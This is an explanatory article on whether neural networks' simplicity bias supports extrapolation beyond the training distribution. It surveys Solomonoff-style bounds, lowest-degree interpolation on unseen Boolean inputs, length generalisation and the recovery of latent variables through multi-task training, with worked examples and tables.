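The 20 bits of loss came all at once, just after the shift, when an accurate prediction mattered most. Solomonoff's bound allows this because it limits only the total error, not the error at any particular time. Chernov and colleagues note that the method's universality rules out useful statements about particular times.

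A related result in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) has the same gap. If the generating program is s bits long and the sequence is longer than about s/(ε²δ) steps, the learner's probabilities are within ε of the true ones on all but a fraction δ of the steps. With s = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required length is around ten million steps, ignoring constants. The 1% of steps that the bound doesn't cover could all come just after a shift.

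Chernov and colleagues also bound the error that remains after the learner has seen some data x. Apart from small terms, this error is at most K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that produces μ when given x. They give the example of a sequence that repeats one random image of 512 × 512 pixels forever. Solomonoff's original bound allows about 6.3 million bits of error, the full description length of the image, but the new bound falls to a constant once the learner has seen one copy. In the example with the exception, the training data contain no information about inputs above 100, so about 20 bits of possible error remain after any amount of training.

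Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable. Bushnaq's post includes a computable version that considers only programs within fixed limits on length, memory and running time. Its total loss exceeds that of any such program by at most the program's length. If one of these programs predicts well both before and after a shift, the learner will eventually do about as well. This version is still impractical, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

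### The same argument for neural networks

Bushnaq then replaces programs with the parameter settings of a neural network. The learner starts with equal weight on every setting in a large box, updates by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of all the networks. Choose any setting w* as a reference. Let V be the fraction of the box in which the network's log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Then after N examples,

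total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + log₂(1/V) + Nε.

The proof is the same as before, except that it keeps a region of settings instead of one program. The term log₂(1/V) replaces description length, and is about 30 bits if one setting in a billion matches w*.

The bound holds after a shift because the networks are required to match on every input. Singular learning theory, an established account of Bayesian learning in neural networks, instead uses the volume of parameter settings whose average error on the training distribution is small. That volume is generally larger, so it gives a tighter bound, but the bound applies only to new examples from the training distribution.

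Suppose a network learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs. One in a billion of its settings does this correctly, and only one in a thousand of those also works indoors. After outdoor training, the learner's weight is spread over all the settings that work outdoors, and 99.9% of them fail on some indoor photographs. The proof replaces the predictions of every network in the region with those of w*, and this step fails at the first indoor photograph on which a network in the region disagrees with w*. Counting only settings that work in both places raises the bound on the loss from about 30 bits to about 40, so the shift could add about 10 bits of loss. If some inputs will never occur, such as extremely bright images, leaving them out of the matching condition gives a tighter bound.

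Bushnaq proves this bound, but it shows only that the learner favours functions with a large volume of parameter settings, not that those functions are simple. Bushnaq offers two conjectures about whether they are. The first is that a learner that averages over programs can match a learner that averages over networks, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true. The second is the converse, and it matters more for extrapolation. Under it, the network learner can match any short program, apart from a fixed penalty for building a general-purpose computer out of the network's parameters. Every short program would then have a large volume.

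Neither conjecture has a proof. Bushnaq expects the converse to fail for some architectures, because a family of polynomials would count as a neural network under the post's definition. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a general-purpose computer, but Bushnaq could not prove the converse even for these transformers.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related result for transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. If the shortest program for a function has length K, the smallest weight norm needed to compute it approaches K/log₂K as K grows, in units set by the step. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight can encode about log₂K bits. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so may favour short programs.

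The theorem describes the smallest solution that exists but doesn't show that training finds it. It also doesn't settle Bushnaq's converse, which concerns volume. Musat finds that for very wide networks with independently drawn random weights, either small norms almost never occur or almost every network fails to produce any output. Large random weights might still favour short programs, but nobody has shown this for these networks.

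### When the true model is the simplest fit

A bound on total error doesn't help someone who needs the first prediction after a shift to be right. For that, we need a stronger assumption. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, consider the case where many parameter settings β minimise the expected loss on the training distribution. They assume that the true setting β* has the smallest complexity R(β) among them, where R might be the sum of squared weights. They also assume that the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same after the shift. Their learner minimises

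average training loss + λ · R(β),

where λ determines how much simplicity counts.

In what Ge and colleagues call the constant-gap regime, every other best fit is more complex than β* by at least Δ. With n samples, chance can make a wrong setting look better by an amount of order √(log n / n). Ge and colleagues choose λ so that the extra penalty on a wrong setting, at least λΔ, is several times larger than this. But λ still shrinks as n grows, so the penalty distorts the estimate of β* less and less. They prove that the excess loss on the new distribution then falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. One term in their bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it.

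The vanishing-gap regime is meant for cases where other best fits have complexity arbitrarily close to that of β*. It requires any best fit whose complexity is higher by Δ to lie within a distance Δ^τ of β*, where τ is at least 9. The rate is n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)), or about n^(−0.93) for τ = 9. The distance condition is too strong for those cases. With τ = 9, a best fit one billionth away from β* would need a complexity at least 0.1 higher. But Ge and colleagues also assume that R is smooth, so a small enough step changes R only slightly. No continuous family of best fits through β* can satisfy both conditions, and without such a family the theorem reduces to the constant-gap case.

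Both theorems require β* to be unique, which is rarely true of neural networks. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes neither its function nor the sum of its squared weights. Ge and colleagues expect their results to extend to groups of equivalent settings, but leave the proof to future work.

The experiment that motivated this theory used a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture. Its training images showed circles that varied in three ways, giving eight possible combinations: light or dark background, blue or red circle, and large or small size. Ge and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 images from each of four combinations, a baseline and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The model then produced accurate images of the other four combinations, which differ from the baseline in at least two attributes.

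To compare this solution with others, Ge and colleagues used a much smaller network and a simpler task. They represented each combination as a point with three coordinates and trained the network to return its input unchanged. A network trained on inputs near the four original points also gave correct outputs near the four held-out points. They then trained more than a hundred networks to give correct outputs near the original points but altered outputs near the held-out ones. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights and biases than the first.

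This supports the assumption for one task where the true function is very simple. If one of the altered functions had generated the data, the same preference for small weights would have led to the wrong answer, as it does when a shortcut is simpler than the true rule. Ge and colleagues compared weights only in the small network, so we don't know whether the diffusion model's solution was also the simplest by this measure.

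### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

Researchers first looked for a simplicity bias by drawing a network's parameters at random and recording which function it computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues found in 2018 that simple functions were far more common than complex ones. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a more detailed study by Mingard and colleagues of networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−C), where C is a complexity measure based on a standard compression algorithm. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution made little difference. Other complexity measures gave similar results, including in a 2023 study of transformers by Bhattamishra and colleagues.

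More recent work shows that the strength of this bias depends on the architecture. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam’s razor*, proves that as a certain layered machine gets deeper, the distribution of its outputs moves towards algorithmic probability, the probability that a random program would produce each output. With still more depth, the machine ends up computing only the constants true and false. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on networks whose special activation functions make them favour complex functions, and on transformers whose simplicity bias is so strong that they fail to learn from some noisy datasets.

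These studies make it plausible that many standard networks favour functions that are simple by common measures. They are weaker evidence about extrapolation, because a function can be simple and fit the training data but still be wrong elsewhere, and because sampling random parameters can't show which functions training will find.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

Bushnaq's learner averages over every parameter setting in the box. Gradient descent starts from one setting and makes small changes that reduce the loss, so it may never reach a simple solution even if that solution has a large volume.

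Parity is an example of a short program that is hard for gradient descent to find. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of 10 particular bits, out of 100, are 1. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 bits, so specifying the choice takes only about 44 bits. But if the inputs are random, any nine of those 10 bits carry no information about the output, so a network that has found nine of them does no better than one that has found none. *Sometimes less is more* describes theoretical work that identifies this lack of useful intermediate steps as the main obstacle to learning parity by gradient descent.

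The question is how much this difference matters on ordinary data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with random sampling on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Random sampling here means picking at random from all the weight settings that classify every training image correctly. Finding such settings by trial and error would take far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight could only be −1 or 1. For their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights, the test accuracies were:

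| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even a random setting that fits 30 images generalises to some extent. Gradient descent does much better with 30 images, but its advantage on digits falls from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5 with 600 images. The advantage also shrinks in most other cases, although not always steadily. Pakman and colleagues suggest this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found a large advantage for gradient descent used at most 32 training images, while one that found little or none used much more data.

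This partly answers the objection. At least in these networks, Bayesian sampling describes gradient descent poorly when data are scarce and better when they are plentiful. The difference also favoured gradient descent in these tests. However, all the test images came from the training distribution, so the two methods could still extrapolate very differently. The theorems of Ge and Musat avoid the comparison with Bayesian sampling, but they assume that the learner finds the best solution, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

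*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises the related objection that a model can predict text well without averaging over the programs that might have produced it. It proposes a test using sequences that appear equally predictable by ordinary statistical measures, but where the shortest programs that generate them differ in length. If a model approximates Solomonoff induction, its predictions should depend on the programs as well as the surface statistics.

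### Simplicity depends on the language

In one programming language, adding the exception that applied only above 100 made the program 20 bits longer. In another, the program for the plain rule could be the longer one by 20 bits. A learner using that language would make the opposite prediction for numbers above 100, with the same confidence.

Changing the language adds only a constant to Solomonoff's bound, so its effect fades as data accumulate. This usual reply helps little with extrapolation, because the disagreement is about inputs for which there are no data yet. Sterkenburg points out that the probabilities two languages give to any particular sequence can differ by any factor. Any computable learner also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of language, so saying that neural networks approximate it is uninformative unless one specifies the language.

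*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a better reply, proposing to replace absolute simplicity with accessibility. Information is accessible if the learner can retrieve it with a short string, given everything the learner already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy can find it from the title. The paper defines Solomonoff induction relative to this existing information and proves that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. A language designed around an unseen exception contains such information.

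This deals well with languages rigged in advance. It helps less when two people have different background knowledge, since each will find different hypotheses accessible. It also gives no practical way to count the bits a particular network needs for a rule or an exception.

### Does the theory assume what it should justify?

The derivation of Solomonoff's bound works for any positive weights. If a predictor starts with weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's loss by at most log₂(1/w). The theorem would still hold if the exception had half the weight and the plain rule had a millionth. Sterkenburg argues that the method succeeds because every computable process gets some weight, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. The bound is smaller when the true process has more weight, but it doesn't show that simple processes are more likely to be true.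 Ge and colleagues assume that the true model is the simplest one that fits the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that every learner needs some assumption of this kind, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Their example is a variant of the line and the cubic that uses whole numbers from 0 to 18 and arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The two candidates, x and x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), give the same values at the data points 4, 8 and 11.

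Choosing a small family of functions doesn't determine which of the two candidates to prefer, because they belong to different families of the same size. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Past experience can't justify the choice from scratch either, because predicting which preference will work on the next problem is a learning problem of the same kind. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a bias towards accessible programs is the best available starting point, since no method the learner could have used will do much better.

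This defence compares the learner with other predictors rather than with the truth, so it doesn't need to assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg accepts the underlying theorem but points out that no computable learner can have such a guarantee against all computable predictors. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable learner that predicts bits, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the learner gives a probability of at most ½. The learner then has a loss of at least one bit at every step. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the learner and make the same choices, so another computable predictor could get every bit right.

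Every computable learner does badly on some computable data. Sterkenburg argues that finding a simplicity bias in neural networks can only be a starting point, and that the useful question is which kinds of data the bias suits.

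## Theory: what the lowest-degree solution does on unseen inputs

For functions of binary inputs, researchers can say fairly exactly which data a simplicity bias suits. They have proved which function certain learners choose when part of the input space is missing from training, measuring a function's simplicity by its degree.

### Binary functions as sums of products

When every input variable is −1 or 1, a function's Fourier–Walsh expansion is a weighted sum of products of distinct variables. The weight on each product is the average, over all possible inputs, of that product times the function's output.

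Take a majority vote among three voters, where 1 means yes and −1 means no. To find the weight on x₁x₂x₃, multiply that product by the result of the vote in each of the eight possible cases. In the two cases where all voters agree, this gives 1. In the six cases with a two-to-one split, it gives −1. The average is (2 − 6)/8 = −½. The other weights follow in the same way, so

majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

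The majority vote has degree 3. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares functions more finely by their degree profiles, which list the sum of squared weights at each degree, from highest to lowest. The majority vote's profile is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). When two profiles differ, the function with the smaller entry at the first difference counts as lower.

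### Training on only part of the domain

Abbe and colleagues study a setting they call generalisation on the unseen. The training data contain every input in one part of the domain, with its correct output, and none from the rest. The learner fits these data perfectly, so all of its error is extrapolation error.

The lowest-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest degree profile among all those that fit the seen part. It is unique, because if two different interpolators tied for the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and have a lower profile than either.

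For example, let the target be x₀x₁, which is 1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Suppose the pair (−1, −1) never appears in training. Every training pair then has at least one input equal to 1, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1. The right-hand side has degree 1 and fits all the training data.

| x₀ | x₁ | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | Smaller of x₀ and x₁ |
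|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 (unseen) | −1 (unseen) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Any function of these two variables that fits the seen pairs has the form

(1 − a)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + a·x₀x₁

and predicts −3 + 4a at the unseen pair. The number a is called the leakage. It is 0 for the lowest-degree interpolator, ½ for the smaller of the two inputs and 1 for the true function.

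A learner that chooses the lowest degree therefore predicts −3 where the correct value is 1. If the data had come from x₀ + x₁ − 1 instead, the training examples would have been identical and the same learner would have been right. A learner with a bias towards low degree extrapolates correctly only if the target is the lowest-degree function that fits the training examples.

### Proofs for simple models, experiments for transformers

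Abbe and colleagues prove that three kinds of model have this bias. One is the random features model, a network whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. With d input variables, the squared weight of a product of k variables in a typical hidden unit shrinks like 1/dᵏ. Giving such a product a weight of c therefore requires output weights whose squares sum to roughly c²dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

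In the example above, the sum is roughly a²d² for the product plus 2(1 − a)²d for the two linear terms, ignoring constants. This is smallest when a is of order 1/d, so the leakage disappears as the number of inputs grows. The theorem assumes that the target depends on only a few of the inputs, the number of hidden units grows without limit, and the activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) can express every degree needed. The common ReLU activation doesn't fully meet the last condition. In one test with x₀ fixed at 1, a ReLU model replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, as expected, but split the weight of x₀x₃x₄x₅ equally between that product and x₃x₄x₅.

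The other two proofs concern linear networks, which can compute only a constant plus a weighted sum of their inputs. Suppose the target is 2 + 3x₁ and x₁ is always 1 in training. If the initial weights are small enough, the network learns the constant 5, so at x₁ = −1 it predicts 5 instead of −1. The constant at the output grows quickly from the start, while the influence of x₁ grows slowly because it passes through a product of small weights. The constant therefore removes the error before x₁ has much influence. The proofs cover networks of any depth in which each input has its own chain of weights, and two-layer fully connected networks whose initial weights meet a certain condition. The result is a conjecture for deeper fully connected networks.

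The evidence for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can use information from every other, on all seen inputs of length 15. When the target was x₀x₁, the learned function's weight on x₀x₁ ended up close to zero. Another target was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring variables, with the 15 variables arranged in a circle. The transformer again learned the lowest-degree interpolator, even though that function lacks the target's symmetry.

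The bias is weaker in some other networks. Ordinary multilayer networks showed some leakage, meaning they learned part of the higher-degree solution. So did some transformers with causal attention, where each position can use only earlier ones, as in GPT-style models. With one of two relevant bits fixed, their leakage ranged from about 0 to 0.55 depending on the bits' positions, but it never exceeded 0.17 when the model also had position embeddings, which mark each input's place in the sequence. An encoder-only transformer almost recovered the true function when the target was a product of four variables and there were no other inputs. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought the low-degree solution back.

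No one seems to have proved that transformers are biased towards low-degree functions. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, describe the evidence for this bias as limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. Their theorem gives a better guarantee for low-degree targets, but only on new inputs from the training distribution. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related bias, towards low sensitivity, for transformers with random weights. On sufficiently long inputs, these transformers almost never compute a function whose output can be changed, whatever the input, by flipping a single bit. The product of all the bits is such a function, but so is the degree-1 function that returns the first bit. A bias towards low sensitivity can therefore favour different functions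 from a bias towards low degree.

### Inputs longer than any in training

Longer inputs are a common example of an unseen domain. One way to model length is to count the −1s and treat 1 as an empty slot. Suppose the target is the product of k variables and no training input contains more than r values of −1. Let yᵢ be 1 when xᵢ is −1 and 0 otherwise, so that xᵢ = 1 − 2yᵢ. Multiplying out the target gives terms with up to k of the y's. Every term with more than r of them is zero on all training inputs, so the lowest-degree interpolator drops it. With k = 2 and r = 1, for example, the target is

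1 − 2y₀ − 2y₁ + 4y₀y₁.

Dropping the last term leaves x₀ + x₁ − 1, as before.

Abbe and colleagues prove that the average squared error over all inputs is then larger than the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For k = 15 variables and at most r = 10 values of −1, this bound is 1,001², or about a million, even though every correct output is −1 or 1. The multilayer network they trained on this task didn't follow the formula exactly, but it learned less of the full product as the training inputs got shorter.

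Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, model a longer input as one that uses more variables. In training, only the first few variables vary and the rest stay at 1. Replacing a variable that is always 1 with a constant lowers the degree without changing the fit to the training data, so the lowest-degree interpolator ignores the variables that never varied. If the target depends on any of those variables, the interpolator fails on longer inputs. For example, if the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is fixed at 1 during training, the lowest-degree fit is 4x₁ + 3, which is off by 6 whenever x₂ is −1. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on three-digit addition may ignore later digits for the same reason, and that a few five-digit examples can prevent this.

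The architecture can also change the building blocks that determine degree. If the learner receives only the combination u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the lowest-degree fit is 5u, which equals 4x₁ + 3x₂ and is correct everywhere. Choosing u, however, requires knowing the ratio of the two weights in advance. In the version that Chen and colleagues give, the learner also receives 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. By their definition, the lowest-degree fit is then still 4x₁ + 3, so the example works only without this second combination.

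Position embeddings are a more realistic case. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified attention model, embeddings based on absolute position give zero weight to interactions among positions that training never used. If the weights depend only on the distance between two positions, what the model learns on short inputs carries over to long ones, provided the target uses only distances that appeared in training.

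A different measure of simplicity would also change the outcome, since a short program can multiply any number of inputs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) analyses a learner that picks the least complex function that fits the training data, where complexity can be program length. This learner is correct on inputs of every length once its training inputs are long enough to distinguish all candidates up to the target's complexity. No algorithm can guarantee this with shorter training inputs. The result assumes an exhaustive search for the simplest function, so it doesn't describe gradient descent.

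### Inputs that are not binary

Binary inputs turn out to be a special case. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, repeated the product task with inputs that could be −1, 0 or 1. At least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 was again the lowest-degree fit. The transformer instead settled very close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

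which has degree 4. This looks complicated, but checking all nine pairs of inputs shows that it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂.

| Unseen pair | True product | Lowest-degree fit | Degree-4 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 (either order) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

"Take the smaller input" is a short rule despite its high degree, so the transformer may still have had a simplicity bias that degree doesn't capture. Abbe and colleagues had already suggested that description length might often be a better measure of simplicity than degree for reasoning tasks. The short rule was closer to the truth than the lowest-degree fit, but it was wrong on three of the four unseen pairs.

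The result depends partly on the training setup. Pushkin and colleagues obtained the degree-4 function with a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.00001, the rate that had produced the lowest-degree solution for binary inputs, the weights had not settled after six million steps, although the weight on x₁x₂ was clearly not approaching zero. Pushkin and colleagues also trained longer than the earlier study, which stopped once the loss was low enough.

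For random features, the binary result provably does not carry over in general to inputs with more than two values. Suppose the target is the constant 1, x₁ is always 1 in training, and the other inputs take at least three values. A model with the activation (1 + x)² then converges to ⅖x₁ + ⅗ as it grows, so at x₁ = −1 it predicts 0.2 instead of 1. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the bias towards the lowest-degree solution returns if the random weights are made very small while the number of inputs stays fixed, or if the inputs are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which −1 and 1 are the simplest case.

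### Changing what transformers learn

Researchers have tried to change this behaviour by building in assumptions about the target. Abbe and colleagues penalised outputs that changed when the inputs were reordered, which reduced the transformer's error on the circular task from 8.14 to 0.95.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, changed the attention mechanism, through which each position draws on information from others. They added an adjustable mask that starts out strongly suppressing every interaction the task does not need. They also tried setting the initial query and key weights, from which a transformer computes its attention, to produce the same pattern. These are the average accuracies on unseen inputs over five runs:

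| Task | Standard transformer | Better of two query–key methods | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Circular sum of products | 4.1% | 59.1% | 99.2% |
| Majority of three | 60.1% | 70.0% | 100% |

On a fourth task, with continuous outputs, the mask reduced the unseen loss from 14.98 to 5.44 but did not recover the target. The query–key methods were unreliable because training soon erased their initial pattern, whereas it barely changed the mask. The mask also needed large starting values. For the product of two inputs, values of ±5 left accuracy at 0%, ±10 gave 59% on average and ±20 gave 100%. Random masks of the same size didn't help on this task, which rules out the extra parameters as the explanation.

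Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes prior knowledge of which inputs should interact. The mask also doesn't make the transformer better at extrapolating in general. If the target had been "take the smaller input", which gives the same outputs as the product on all three seen pairs, the same masked network would have extrapolated incorrectly.

Sometimes the data contain indirect evidence about the missing cases. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict a row of binary cells, where each cell's next value depends on whether it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray excluded the output for one from the training loss. With values coded as −1 and 1, the lowest-degree fit to the other seven would predict −7 times the correct value. But the transformers had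 to predict four steps ahead, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors in later cells that the loss did include.

Only 8 of 80 runs recovered the hidden output after 50 passes through the data. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first. For a related rule with wider neighbourhoods, all ten runs succeeded with multi-step prediction and none did with single-step prediction. Gray also checked with an equation solver that two steps of data determine the hidden outputs, while one step does not constrain them at all. The single-step case matches generalisation on the unseen, where the training data contain no evidence about the missing outputs.

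## Theory: when training on many tasks recovers the hidden variables

A rule's degree depends on the variables the learner receives, so a rule that multiplies many pixels together may reduce to a single latent variable. If a network first recovered the latent variables, a preference for low degree could then lead it to the right rule. But latent variables generally cannot be identified from observations alone.

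### Several sets of latent variables can explain the same data

Suppose two hidden switches, z₁ and z₂, are each set to 1 or −1 by an independent fair coin toss. An observer sees two lamps. The first lamp is on (1) when the switches agree and off (−1) when they differ, so x₁ = z₁z₂. The second lamp matches the second switch, so x₂ = z₂. All four lamp patterns occur equally often, as they would if the lamps were set by independent coin tosses. An observer who takes the lamps to be the hidden variables will therefore fit any amount of data as well as one who knows about the switches.

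There are 24 ways to match the four lamp patterns with the four settings of two binary variables. These fall into groups of 8 that differ only in the order or signs of the variables, which leaves three different explanations: the pair z₁ and z₂, the pair z₁z₂ and z₂, or the pair z₁ and z₁z₂. With three switches and three lamps there are 840 explanations, and with four there are more than 54 billion. The latent variables are independent fair coins in all of them, so assuming independence doesn't narrow the choice.

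Continuous data have the same problem. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, an essay accompanying Zhang and colleagues' theorems, traces this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 work. Researchers usually respond by restricting the generating process, for example to linear functions, or by using data from interventions on the latent variables. The essay points out that the training of large language models doesn't obviously satisfy such restrictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore require only that the map from latent to observed variables is invertible. They rely on the tasks and the learner's simplicity bias to choose among the explanations.

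### A single task does not repay the cost of a representation

In this setting, all variables are binary and a task is a function that the learner must compute from the observations x. The learner can compute it directly, or it can first compute a representation Φ(x), with as many outputs as there are latent variables, and then apply a function g to those outputs. The complexity of a direct solution is its degree. The complexity of a two-stage solution is the degree of g plus the degrees of all the outputs of Φ.

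The direct way to report the first switch, z₁, from the lamps is to compute x₁x₂, which has complexity 2. A representation that recovers both switches computes x₁x₂ and x₂, which together have complexity 3. Reading off the first output with g adds 1, for a total of 4.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single task there is always a direct solution at least as simple as the two-stage one. If g multiplies several outputs of Φ, the degree of the result is at most the sum of their degrees. Substituting Φ into g therefore gives a direct solution whose degree is no higher than the complexity of the two-stage solution. The essay compares this to someone who only needs to solve equations of the form x³ = a, and so would take cube roots without working out a general formula for cubics.

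The result depends on measuring complexity by degree. If complexity is measured by description length instead, a representation can be worthwhile even for one task, because a program that uses the same intermediate quantity several times is often shorter if it computes that quantity once and stores it.

### Many tasks can share the cost

The complexity of Φ counts only once, however many tasks use it. Suppose every task is to compute a weighted sum of the two switches, such as 3z₁ + 2z₂, with different weights each time. This sum has degree 1 in the switches but degree 2 in the lamps, where it becomes 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂. For n tasks, the degrees add up to 2n when each task is computed directly from the lamps, and to n + 3 with the shared representation, where the 3 comes from Φ. The shared representation therefore has the lower total from the fourth task on.

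By the general theorem, using a shared representation Φ gives a lower total degree than separate direct solutions if it reduces the tasks' degrees by a combined total of more than d², where d is the number of latent variables. The d binary latent variables can produce at most 2ᵈ different observations, and every function on so few inputs agrees with one of degree at most d. Each of Φ's d outputs therefore needs degree at most d, so Φ adds at most d² to the total. With ten latent variables, Φ adds at most 100, so it is enough for 101 tasks to each become one degree simpler.

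Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why broad training objectives produce useful representations. Predicting the next word in varied text means solving very many prediction tasks at once. The theorem also gives a reason to doubt objectives that only require a network to reproduce its input, because the network can copy the input, a solution of degree 1 that no representation can improve on. Filling in hidden patches of an image is probably a better objective, because knowing what the image shows could make the missing patches much simpler to predict.

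### If all tasks are equally likely, no representation is better than another

A saving above d² means that some representation is better than none, but it doesn't determine which one is cheapest. The answer depends on which tasks the learner faces. This table compares the switches with the lamps as representations for three tasks:

| Task | Degree using the switches | Degree using the lamps |
|---|---|---|
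| z₁ | 1 | 2 |
| z₂ | 1 | 1 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

If the three tasks are equally common, the two representations tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general when tasks come uniformly from all functions of the latent variables. As the number of tasks grows, every representation that preserves all the information approaches the same average degree per task. Changing between such representations only reshuffles the set of all functions, so the average degree stays the same. The degree of Φ itself disappears from the average, because it is at most d² in total and the learner spreads it over more and more tasks.

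They call this a "no free lunch" theorem for representations, after Wolpert's. The essay's example is representing an image by its content, which makes it easy to name the objects but doesn't help predict the exact colour of the central pixel.

### A few simple tasks are enough to break the tie

Real tasks are not a uniform sample. Most questions people ask about a photograph concern what is in it, and few concern the colour of one pixel. Zhang and colleagues model this preference by generating each task in two steps. First they draw a limit k between 1 and d, giving each possible limit a positive probability. Then they draw a function uniformly from those of degree at most k in the true latent variables. A limit of d allows every function, so if d is drawn 99% of the time, the tasks are nearly uniform.

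Even so, as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the optimal representation consists of the true latent variables, up to their order and signs. No learner can do better, because it cannot find out which variable is "first" or which value the designer labelled 1.

The proof compares the true latent variables with another representation, w. It takes all functions of degree at most k in the true variables and rewrites them in terms of w. The number of functions stays the same. If the set changes, each new function has degree above k and replaces one of degree at most k, so the average degree can rise but never fall. For k = 1, the average stays the same only if each true variable has degree 1 in w. A non-constant function of degree 1 whose values are always −1 or 1 must be a single variable or its negative, so w can then differ from the true variables only in order and sign.

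In the example with two switches, suppose the limit is 1 for one task in a hundred and 2 for the rest. The tasks with limit 2 don't favour either representation. A typical task with limit 1 has degree 1 in the switches and 2 in the lamps, so using the switches lowers the total degree by 0.01 per task, averaged over all tasks. Recovering the switches adds 3 to the total and copying the lamps adds 2, so the switches give the lower total after about 100 tasks.

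### Limits of the recovery theorem

The argument works only if the limit k is sometimes 1. If task outputs can only be −1 or 1, a non-constant task of degree 1 is one of the latent variables or its negative, so the learner occasionally receives as a label what it is supposed to discover. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but stress that the probability that k = 1 can be tiny, and conjecture that in many settings the requirement is unnecessary.

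It is not always unnecessary, as their own counterexample with three latent variables shows. Let w₁ = z₁, w₂ = z₁z₂ and w₃ = z₁z₃. Then:

| Product of the true variables | Same function in terms of w |
|---|---|
| z₁ | w₁ |
| z₂ | w₁w₂ |
| z₃ | w₁w₃ |
| z₁z₂ | w₂ |
| z₁z₃ | w₃ |
| z₂z₃ | w₂w₃ |
| z₁z₂z₃ | w₁w₂w₃ |

Every product of at most two true variables is also a product of at most two w's, so tasks with limits 2 and 3 cannot distinguish the two sets, and only tasks with limit 1 can. Zhang and colleagues expect such cases to be rare with more variables, because w would have to give the same functions as the true variables at every limit from 2 upwards. That seems plausible if all those limits occur. But the same substitution, which multiplies every variable except the first by z₁, preserves the set of functions of degree at most k for every even k, with any number of variables. So if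 all the tasks have even limits, no number of them will identify the true variables.

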